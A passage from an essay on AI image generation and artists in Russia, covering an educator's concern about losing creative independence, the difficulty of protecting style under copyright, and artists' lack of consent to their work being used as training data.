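Ekaterina Nadezhkina directs the arts centre at MSU-BIT, a joint Russian-Chinese university. She told the news agency TASS that neural networks could deprive the people who use them of their role as independent creators, as Salakhova (2026) reported in *Нейросеть создала картину, но кто настоящий автор?* She proposes keeping practical classes and live contact with mentors, and having students compare AI work with traditional art. This is compatible with Zaitsev's view that the quality of the result depends on the artist's skill, since students have to acquire that skill somewhere.

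Objections about style are harder to turn into a legal claim, because copyright generally protects particular works and leaves anyone free to imitate a style. The artists Remeslo interviewed discussed style alongside authorship. It matters to them because clients often choose an illustrator for a recognisable manner. People have always imitated other artists' styles, but they needed years of practice and could produce only so many pictures a week. A generator removes both limits, so an artist can lose the advantage of a personal style even if nobody copies their pictures.

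Lack of consent is the strongest ground for objecting, because it doesn't depend on whether AI images are any good. A developer copies artists' pictures without asking or paying, and uses them to build a product that competes with the same artists. Shpak and Koptseva (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Art World*, treat training data as part of the copyright problem, and the lawyer Maria Samartseva (2025) covers it in a separate article, *Использование охраняемых произведений при машинном обучении генеративного искусственного интеллекта*. The usual defence is that people also learn from pictures without asking. The doughnut agent best supports that defence, since it followed a public tutorial whose maker wanted viewers to copy the method. Most artists who put a portfolio online were looking for clients and didn't want to be copied.

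A studio can avoid part of the problem by training on its own projects, as CGF does with some of its tools. The animators may never have agreed to this use of their shots, but the studio probably doesn't need to ask them unless their contracts provide otherwise, because it usually owns the rights under the rule for employees' work.
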